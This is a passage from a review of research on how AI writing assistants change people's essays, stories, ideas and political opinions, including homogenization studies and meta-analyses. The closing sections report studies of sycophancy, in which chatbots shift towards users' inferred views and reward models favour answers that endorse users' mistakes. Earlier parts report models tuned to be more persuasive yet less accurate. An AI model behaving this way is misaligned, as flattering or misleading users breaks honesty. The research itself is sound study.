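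The students' revisions changed the embeddings of their essays only slightly, and in various directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and moved the essays into a region that contained none of the human ones. When asked for a general revision, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives. The students typically changed the frequency of each type of word by less than 5%.

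Essays that all move in the same direction can stay as different from each other as before, so a shared shift does not by itself show homogenization. Abdulhai and colleagues say the revised essays were also less diverse, but the arrows on their maps mainly show a shared shift. In the trial with 100 people, the heavy users' essays did form a tight cluster. However, the map used t-SNE, a technique that is good at keeping similar texts together but does not reliably show how spread out a group is.

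The most striking claim is that models change an essay's meaning even when asked to make only small corrections. One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Asked to revise for grammar, Claude changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

How much the essays changed depended heavily on the instructions. The paper's "minimal edit" prompt asked models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites large changes. The grammar prompt was narrower, but in the main comparison the models also received the expert's comments, which often asked for better evidence or reasoning. Without those comments, Gemini's grammar edits moved the essays by an average of 0.04 on the map and GPT-5 mini's by 0.05. The equivalent figures for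 the "minimal" rewrites were 0.35 and 0.24. People who ask only for grammar corrections can therefore expect far smaller changes than the headline result suggests, though they should still check the argument.

### A narrower range of styles

Rewriting can also make people's styles more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 computer science abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories, all written before ChatGPT's release. They used neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text".

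The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five features such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words, and compared the variance of this score before and after rewriting. The main results cover twelve combinations of model, kind of text and instruction (either to rephrase or to improve grammar). Variance fell significantly in ten of them, by 18% to 51% (the abstract gives a range of 21% to 50%), which means that standard deviation fell by roughly 9% to 30%.

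The variance fell less when Gemini rephrased the stories, and that drop could be due to chance. It rose by 23% when Llama edited the abstracts for grammar. So a tuned model doesn't always narrow the range of styles, even when it rewrites every text.

Two texts can be equally complex and have nothing else in common, so a narrower range of complexity doesn't mean that texts are more similar overall. Some of the features also depend on length. A model that shortened long texts and expanded short ones could reduce the variance of those features without making people's vocabularies more alike.

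Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the rewritten texts revealed less about their writers. They used speeches from the US Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and reactions to news articles, all by people whose traits were known. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The table gives average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The last column shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing disappeared after rewriting.

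| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The errors were systematic, and after rewriting the classifiers more often took writers for Democrats, men and older people. Making traits harder to infer helps privacy, but Sourati and colleagues worry that it could also hinder psychologists and doctors who look for signs of depression in people's language.

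The classifiers learned only from original texts, so some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar wording rather than lost information. Training new classifiers on rewritten texts could show how much information remains. A separate analysis of individual words suggests that the loss is uneven. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, and rewriting removed most of that difference. But Sourati and colleagues also describe the link between extraversion and pronouns as weakened, when the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, a small change that made it no longer statistically significant.

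### Whether rewriting keeps the meaning

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting makes style more uniform but keeps the core meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it changes the meaning. The two teams measured different things, so their conclusions conflict less than they appear to.

Sourati and colleagues compared the embedding of each text with that of its rewritten version and found a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases. This shows that these texts kept their subject and most of their content, but embeddings can miss a reversed argument. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit stories by how much the information differed, and the average rating was 2.97 out of 3. A story usually has no thesis to reverse, so these ratings are weak evidence about arguments.

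Abdulhai and colleagues instead asked how far a model moved an essay compared with the student who wrote it, and whether it moved different essays the same way. A change can be small in absolute terms and still much larger than the writer would have made. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95, the straight-line distance is

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.95)} \approx 0.32$$

This is about as large as the shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues found for the "minimal" rewrites. The two teams used different embedding models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a similarity of 0.95 can still accompany a shift that Abdulhai and colleagues would call large.

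The tasks also differed. Sourati and colleagues asked for rewording, mostly with instructions to keep or clarify the content. Abdulhai and colleagues supplied comments calling for changes to the argument, and two of their five instructions asked the model to add material. It seems likely that plain rewording usually keeps the main content, while substantial revision often alters the emphasis and sometimes the claim. To settle this, researchers would have to ask writers whether the new version still matches what they meant.

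### How readers see the writer

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, came closer to doing that. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposal. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

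The writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of those who did said it expressed their opinion better. But when 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, their impressions from the AI versions matched what the writers had reported about themselves less closely.

On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made writers seem 23.4 points more informative, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry, and readers were more likely to think them well educated and well paid. The three models had similar effects. The average distortion was about 10 points when a model had only the rating or the list of reasons, and 5 to 6 points when it had the writer's full paragraph. Users can therefore reduce the distortion, but not avoid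 it, by writing their own draft first.

Readers' impressions also became more uniform on 22 of the 29 attributes that Röttger and colleagues measured. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. AI help raised the apparent confidence of the least confident-sounding writers by 18.3 points and that of the most confident-sounding by only 2.6. Part of this difference is probably chance, because a paragraph that happened to get unusually low ratings would tend to score higher in any second version. Confident writers also have less room to rise before reaching the top of the scale. But a larger gain for the least confident-sounding writers is what one would expect if an assistant gives everyone much the same tone.

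If an assistant makes both supporters and opponents of a proposal sound more extreme, readers see their opinions as further apart, which is the opposite of homogenization. This can happen even while the assistant makes their tone more alike.

This seems to contradict the neutral essays in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues. One likely reason is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, whereas people who have a model write the whole essay may give it only the question. A model may argue an assigned side more forcefully than its user would, but take neither side when left to choose. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is correct, whether an assistant pushes people towards the middle or the extremes depends largely on whether they tell it their position.

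The distortions also affected how readers treated writers. In a game with real money, 802 readers entrusted slightly more (1.56 pence out of 20) to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. In a further study with 7,996 readers, these paragraphs were also slightly more persuasive. Both advantages were larger when AI had distorted the impression of the writer more.

### Reducing the distortion

Most writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group about the distortions, that group edited the AI paragraphs no more often and liked them just as much. Telling the models to preserve the writer's position did not help significantly either.

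What did work was to have the model write several versions and choose among them, which is called reranking. Using the ratings from the main study, the researchers trained one reward model to predict how readers would place an AI paragraph on the 0 to 100 scale, and another to predict, from the writer's list of reasons, how they would place the writer's own paragraph. If these predictions are $s_{\mathrm{AI}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{own}}$, the AI version seems more extreme than the writer's by

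$$\delta = |s_{\mathrm{AI}} - 50| - |s_{\mathrm{own}} - 50|$$

The system chose the version with the lowest penalty, which was $0.688\,|\delta|$ for versions that were too extreme and $0.448\,|\delta|$ for those that were too moderate. The weights reflect how many writers had objected to each kind of distortion. Suppose a writer's own paragraph would score 70. A version scoring 78 is 8 points too extreme and has a penalty of 5.5, while one scoring 60 is 10 points too moderate and has a penalty of 4.5. The system picks the second, although it is further from the writer's position.

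Reranking cut the exaggeration by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The reranked paragraphs also made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than ordinary AI paragraphs did. Röttger and colleagues argue that these impressions are linked, so a system can't easily remove the exaggeration writers dislike without losing some of the confidence and clarity they want.

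Some of the fall in preference may have come from asking for several answers at once, which can lower their quality. The system generated its candidates this way, using verbalized sampling, while the ordinary paragraphs came from a direct request. A control group that received a randomly chosen candidate would separate this effect from the effect of choosing less extreme text.

If the fall was due mainly to the less extreme text, it suggests how preference tuning could produce such distortions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, success rates of 58.9% and 48.8% against the same opponent imply that writers would choose the ordinary AI paragraph over the reranked one about 60% of the time (an approximation, because it counts ties as losses). As the second section showed, a preference of that size can be enough to make a tuned model give the favoured answer almost every time. Röttger and colleagues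 suspect that raters' preferences are the source of the distortions, but their experiments can't confirm it because every model they tested had already been tuned.

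## Experiments on ideas and stories

People who get ideas from an AI assistant usually produce better stories and suggestions than people who work alone, but their work also tends to be more alike. This increase in similarity is small on average, and in one large experiment AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied. All the experiments below used tuned assistants, so they cannot show whether preference tuning causes the similarity.

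### Story ideas from GPT-4

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write eight-sentence adventure stories for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one AI idea, or with the option of up to five. GPT-4 wrote the ideas as three-sentence plot summaries, which writers could read but not copy and paste. Of the 100 writers offered one idea, 82 asked for it, and of the 98 offered up to five, 93 asked for at least one.

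Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Compared with stories by unaided writers, novelty ratings were 5.4% higher with access to one AI idea and 8.1% higher with five. Ratings of "usefulness", meaning how suitable and publishable a story was, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. The gains were mainly among writers who had scored low on a creativity test that asks for ten unrelated words. With access to five ideas, they wrote stories that were rated about as highly as those of the high scorers, who gained hardly anything.

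Doshi and Hauser then compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with unaided writers' stories, similarity was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with five. Unaided writers' scores spanned 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of that range. The range is a rough measure because it depends on the two most extreme stories, but the effect was clearly modest. Having five ideas to choose from barely reduced the effect, perhaps because all five came from the same model and prompt.

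Writers moved further towards the AI's ideas than towards one another. Writers who could use one AI idea produced stories 4.3 points closer to the AI's ideas than those of unaided writers.

Doshi and Hauser suggest their design may understate how much AI can help, because writers could not change the prompt or discuss the plot with the model. The same design may overstate homogenization, because GPT-4 received the same sentence every time a writer requested an idea about the open seas. People who describe the story they have in mind would probably get more varied plots.

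### Better for each writer, worse for the collection

Doshi and Hauser see a parallel with a social dilemma, where each person gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off if everyone does it. Suppose there are 100 writers, and using AI adds 8 points to the value of a writer's own story. Each writer who uses AI also makes the whole collection slightly less varied, which takes 0.1 points from each of the 100 writers. A writer who starts using AI gains 7.9 points overall, whatever the others do. But if all 100 use it, each gains 8 points and loses 10, ending up 2 points worse off than if nobody had used it.

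The experiment supports the first half of this argument, that individual stories improve. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article by Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that individual work also improved while collective variety fell in other settings, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

The second half is less certain, because the experiment measured how similar the stories were, not how much that similarity harms anyone. Each rater read only six stories, two on each topic, and would hardly have noticed a large collection becoming more uniform. Readers who saw hundreds might start to find the AI-inspired plots stale. The advantage of using AI would then shrink as more people used it, and writers would have a reason to look elsewhere for ideas. The dilemma in the worked example depends on the personal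 gain staying at 8 points however many people use AI.

Writers may not notice the incentive, either. Those with access to AI rated their own stories no more novel or useful than unaided writers rated theirs.

### Comparisons with a shared source that isn't AI

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from the effect of people drawing on the same source. Padmakumar and He therefore included a base model in their essay experiment. Another approach is to give the control group a shared source that isn't AI, which shows whether sharing alone could explain the result.

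*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared brainstorming with ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, to brainstorming with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt. The cards give abstract advice such as "Turn it upside down". Each participant brainstormed on two questions with the deck and two with ChatGPT. One question asked how to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with, and another asked what would happen if gravity became very weak. The analysis covers 33 people.

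Ideas produced with ChatGPT were closer to the average of everyone's ideas than those produced with the cards, at a distance of 0.24 compared with 0.28. If the two tools had the same effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time. But each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives different users similar ideas rather than narrowing each user's own range of ideas.

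These two findings are compatible because the total variance of the ideas is the average variance within each person's list plus the variance between people's averages. If these are 3 and 1, the total is 4, and halving the variance between people lowers it to 3.5 without narrowing anyone's own list. Users can notice repetition in their own list, but they can't tell from it whether a stranger has written the same one.

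However, the evidence for narrowing at the group level is not strong. It comes from embeddings, and when the researchers sorted the ideas into 181 categories by hand, they found no significant difference in how many unique ideas people had. ChatGPT users also covered 27% more categories each. With only 33 people, the study could have missed a small narrowing within individual lists.

If the group result is right, a shared source is not enough to explain it, because everyone who used the cards also drew from the same small deck. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how complete the suggestions are. ChatGPT supplies complete ideas, while card users have to work out what "Turn it upside down" means for a stuffed toy, and they do that differently. This explanation is plausible and doesn't involve preference tuning. A list of complete ideas written by one person would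 be a closer match for ChatGPT than the cards were.

### When AI made a group's ideas more varied

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) used complete ideas in every condition and found the opposite effect. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries read examples and then thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire. In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants in that condition. In the other conditions, ideas from GPT-3.5 replaced a few or many of the human examples.

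People who saw many AI examples produced ideas that differed more from one another but were individually no more original. Diversity also grew faster as the ideas passed from one participant to the next. Seeing only a few AI examples had neither effect.

The control group probably explains much of the contrast with other studies. Its members read one another's recent ideas instead of working alone, and a chain of people who borrow from each other can keep returning to the same few uses. The AI examples brought in ideas from outside the chain. Anderson and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, so the same model seems to reduce variety compared with abstract cards and increase it compared with other people's latest ideas. Whether an assistant makes a group's ideas more alike therefore depends partly on where the members would otherwise get them.

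How alike people's ideas become also depends on whether everyone sees the same suggestions. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment on the same kind of task, in which some of the 460 participants saw seven ideas drawn at random from a pool that GPT-4o had written for each object. As a group, their ideas were no less varied than those of people without AI. The random draw may have helped, since two people with the same object often saw different ideas. People also seemed reluctant to use the list. On average, they submitted nearly two fewer ideas than they were shown, and their ideas were less original than GPT-4o's.

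### One assistant or two

The essay experiment by Kumar and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, compared writing without AI, with one general assistant, and with two assistants that had different roles. For an argumentative essay, one of the two raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants gave feedback in messages of at most 50 words. Of the 419 people recruited, 247 passed the attention check and wrote two usable essays.

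| Help with writing | Similarity of key points | Essay quality compared with no AI (1 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

The increase in similarity with one assistant was statistically significant ($p = 0.033$) but less than 2%. With two assistants, similarity was almost the same as without AI. But the claim that a second assistant helps depends on the difference between one assistant and two, which fell just short of significance ($p = 0.065$). The result is promising but needs repeating with more people.

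If the difference is real, access to more models does not explain it. Kumar and colleagues randomly gave each person in the one-assistant group either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, so both groups as a whole used both models. But each person in the two-assistant group used both, in different roles. Despite this benefit, people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused while writing.

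### The pooled evidence

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that AI makes people's creative work more alike, but their estimates of the effect's size differ. Both report the effect in standard deviations so that they can combine studies that used different measures.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effects from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small but statistically significant average effect of 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen piece made with AI is more typical of its group than a randomly chosen piece made without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

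De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger homogenization when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that they found no strong evidence of differences among the other kinds of task. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so two people who follow an assistant's advice are more likely to end up with the same one. This may also help explain why AI ideas did not reduce variety in the two experiments on unusual uses described above.

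*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a much larger loss of diversity, 0.863 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.398 to 1.328). The review covers 28 studies and 8,214 participants, but most of those studies measured only how creative the work was. The diversity estimate is based on six results from four studies with 1,017 participants, and it falls to 0.656 without one extreme result.

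Even these six results are not fully independent, because two come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, whose two AI groups share one control group. Another comes from a study that seems, from its title and the 60 models it tested, to have compared people's stories with stories written by models, not with stories people wrote with AI. Stories written by models could well be more alike than stories by people who use a model for ideas.

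The interval is probably also too narrow, because the results vary far more than chance would explain and six results are too few to estimate that variation well. A standard correction, which uses a $t$ distribution instead of a normal one, widens the interval to about 0.25 to 1.47, which includes de Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate. Their estimate is the better guide because it draws on more studies and uses a model that allows for several results from one study.

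Neither figure measures the share of diversity lost, because an effect in standard deviations depends on what a study compares. Suppose AI raises average similarity by 0.02. If the similarity of individual pairs of texts has a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. But each text's average similarity to all the others varies less. If that average has a standard deviation of 0.04, the same increase is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

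Publication bias could make both estimates too high. In an experiment with 30 people in each group, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 and journals published only significant increases in similarity, every published estimate from a study of that size would be at least two and a half times the true effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer tested for such bias and concluded that it does not explain their result. Holzner and colleagues had too few studies of diversity to run such tests.

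Related research shows signs of selective publication. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that AI improves people's creative performance by 0.54 standard deviations but notes possible publication bias. When Holzner and colleagues compared the creativity of AI working alone with that of people, correcting for apparently missing studies changed the result from no difference to an advantage for AI of 0.36. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, but the size of the change shows how much selective publication could affect results.

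### After people stop using AI

De Rooij and Biskjaer also report preliminary evidence that homogenization lasts after people stop using AI. If it does, that would be the strongest evidence in these experiments that assistants change how people think, not just what they hand in. But Dolan notes that this part of the analysis relies on a small group of studies, and two experiments that tested people afterwards leave considerable doubt about whether the effect lasts.

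*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students for a month. On days 2 to 6, about half used ChatGPT for creative tasks and the rest worked alone. Nobody could use AI on days 1 and 7 or in a follow-up on day 30. The table shows how similar the students' ideas for using everyday objects were within each group.

| When | Worked alone throughout | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
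|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the creative benefits of ChatGPT disappeared while the homogenization remained. They report a highly significant gap between the groups on day 30, nearly half as large as during use.

If five days with ChatGPT had changed how students think, however, the effect should have been clearest on day 7, but the gap was twice as large on day 30. On a second measure, the spread of the ideas on a two-dimensional map, there was no narrowing on day 7 but clear narrowing on day 30. The day 30 result also comes from a single task, about uses for a sponge. With about 30 people per group, a few who happened to think alike could have produced much of the gap. The significance test would not account for this if it treated every pair of responses as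 independent, since the 465 pairs in a group of 31 all come from the same 31 people.

Students who had got used to ChatGPT may also have kept using it in the following weeks, or even for the follow-up task. The creativity results don't show whether they did. Liu and colleagues say that the groups performed equally well on day 30, but one of their tables shows former ChatGPT users significantly ahead on novelty.

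*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* tested people only minutes after they had used AI. After three rounds with or without AI help, participants played the computer game Snake for a minute and then, on their own, thought of uses for a new object. Those who had seen GPT-4o's ideas did not differ significantly from the control group in originality or in the variety of their own ideas.

A third group had received strategies based on a brainstorming technique called SCAMPER, instead of ideas. Its members' later ideas were less original than those of people who had never had AI help, and more alike, both within each person's list and across the group. Based on this result, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* warns that assistants could reduce collective diversity by teaching everyone the same ways of thinking.

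But SCAMPER is much older than language models, and a teacher who taught it to a whole class might have the same effect. The experiment had no group that learned the technique from a person or a printed sheet, so the lasting similarity may come from the technique and not from the AI.

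## Experiments on opinions

AI assistants can change people's opinions on political and social questions, but most experiments report only how far the average opinion moved, which doesn't show whether people became more alike. Two large experiments from 2026 also measured differences between people. In one, people's opinions on policy proposals became slightly more spread out after they talked to ordinary chatbots. In the other, which covered a range of mostly economic decisions, a chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together.

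### Autocomplete with a built-in bias

Researchers first showed this kind of influence with deliberately biased writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked people whether social media is good for society and prompted a model to suggest text that argued for one side. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended view. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, more than 1,500 people took part. Those who used the assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph that supported the assistant's assigned view, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

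The experiment gave some participants an assistant that favoured social media and others one that opposed it, so it pushed the two groups in opposite directions. This kind of influence makes a population's opinions more alike only if most people's assistants lean the same way.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions.

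People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments explain only part of the shift. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. Selection probably doesn't explain this, because people who reject every suggestion are more likely to have disagreed with the assistant from the start, which would make the shift harder to find.

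In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions again moved from their earlier opinions towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not.

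About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", as *Science News* reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift in their opinions, and neither did telling them afterwards. The researchers don't know why opinions shifted. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or the assistant's arguments may just have been fresh in their minds. If it was only the latter, the effect might fade quickly, but the experiments did not follow people over time.

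Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words. The half-point shift alone doesn't show this, because the average can move without opinions becoming more alike. If a quarter of the people moved two points towards the assistant's position and the rest didn't move, opinions could even have become more varied.

The experimenters also chose the assistant's bias. Tuned models have default leanings, as the earlier measurements showed, but an ordinary assistant may express them less consistently than one instructed to argue for a side. These experiments show how a biased assistant could affect its users, but they don't measure how ordinary assistants affect users now.

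### Ordinary chatbots and policy proposals

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested chatbots without giving them a position to promote. They randomly assigned 4,088 people in the United States to one of 12 policy topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. In the policy discussions, the researchers' only instruction to the model was not to reveal its name or company.

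People rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the design of AI chatbots, and all came from earlier "deliberative polls". In these polls, a representative sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. Hewitt and colleagues could therefore compare the effect of talking to a chatbot with that of talking to other people.

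Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as in the deliberative polls, but the spread of opinion moved in opposite directions. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation of people's ratings was 0.11 higher on the questions about US policy and 0.10 higher on those about AI chatbots, whereas in the deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. If the standard deviation was about 3 before the conversations, an increase of 0.1 is only about 3%, but it is a move away from homogenization.

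The increase may not be due to the conversations. The change over time was significant ($p < 0.01$), but the difference from the control group fell just short of significance ($p = 0.07$). The control group matters because spread can change when people simply answer the same questions twice. In the human discussions that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, variance fell on 91% of questions, but it also fell on almost all questions among people who had not taken part. It fell by more than 10% on 45% of questions among participants, compared with 14% among non-participants. Some of the narrowing in the deliberative polls may therefore have happened without deliberation.

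Hewitt and colleagues also measured the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. It shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations (+0.03, $p = 0.71$). So if the conversations increased the overall spread, they did so mainly by making members of the same party differ more.

The six models had similar effects on people's opinions. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets ($p = 0.01$), and with 12 tests there is an 11% chance of at least one result that strong by luck. The similarity between models is a weak reason to doubt that people could preserve a variety of opinions by using different assistants. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

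Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots didn't narrow the spread, but they did not test this. A chatbot may tell people what they want to hear, while a person with opposing views usually will not.

### How training changes persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion show that training can affect how much a model changes people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss more than 700 political issues, including climate change and public sector pay, with 19 models. According to a London School of Economics summary, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), post-training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Some prompts raised persuasiveness by 27%. Making models bigger or giving them personal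 information about the user mattered less. The most persuasive answers were full of facts and evidence, but they also tended to be less accurate.

These figures measure shifts in a chosen direction, not changes in spread. They matter for homogenization because the loss of spread depends on $\lambda$, the fraction of the way people move towards an assistant's position. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the same position, the standard deviation falls by 10%. If the model is 51% more persuasive, it falls by about 15%. Post-training could therefore make users more alike even if it didn't make the model's own answers less varied.

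It isn't clear that preference tuning has this effect. It rewards answers that people like, which are not always the answers that change their minds. In *DeliberationBench*, people rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most measures, such as how accurate, compelling or enjoyable they found it, but it influenced their opinions about as much as the others did.

A chatbot's answers may also move closer to its user's opinions. In an experiment with 266 people and 50 discussions of controversial topics, participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's answers shifted more and came closer to theirs. Personalizing the chatbot increased both shifts, and personal stories were especially likely to prompt these shifts.

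People can agree more with their chatbots without agreeing more with each other. Suppose one user rates a policy 2, another rates it 6, and an assistant starts at 4 with each of them. If it moves to 3 with the first user and 5 with the second, it is closer to both, but the users are still four points apart.

### Rewards for agreement

Preference tuning could cause this kind of accommodation. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training makes it more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. With $\beta$ as the weight of the KL penalty (they use the symbol for its inverse), their result can be written as

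$$\frac{P^*(\text{agree})}{P^*(\text{disagree})} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{disagree})} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{disagree}}}$$

$P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $P^*$ is the ideally tuned one. $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_{\text{disagree}}$ is the same average over its disagreeing answers. Tuning increases sycophancy whenever $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{disagree}}$. When $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make $m_{\text{agree}}$ larger, even if agreeing answers have lower rewards on average.

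Suppose a model agrees with its users half the time before tuning, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a disagreeing one 55% of the time. If the reward depends only on whether the answer agrees with the user, the tuned model agrees 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. When one user says they support a policy and another says they oppose it, the tuned model takes the same side with both 21% of the time, down from 50% before tuning. Tuning has made the model's answers to each user less varied, while increasing the difference between the answers the two users receive.

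Shapira and colleagues note that the raters' bias need not favour either side of a debate, because it can reward agreement with whichever view the prompt contains. This is the best theoretical argument against the idea that a narrower model must make its users more alike.

They suggest that raters might have such a bias because agreeing answers seem more supportive or because raters share the user's belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as users do when they rate their own conversations, but nobody has tested this.

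Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

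On factual questions, reward models favoured correction more often than agreement. The tests did not include contested political questions, which might produce more sycophancy because raters can't prefer the correct answer when there isn't one.

*AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok on political subjects. Language models played users with different political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots adjusted their agreement, their choice of news sources and their confidence in the same facts to the outlook they inferred. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial view. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. If such answers make real users surer of their opinions, assistants would preserve or widen political differences. But the audit used simulated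 users, so it does not show how the answers affect people's opinions.

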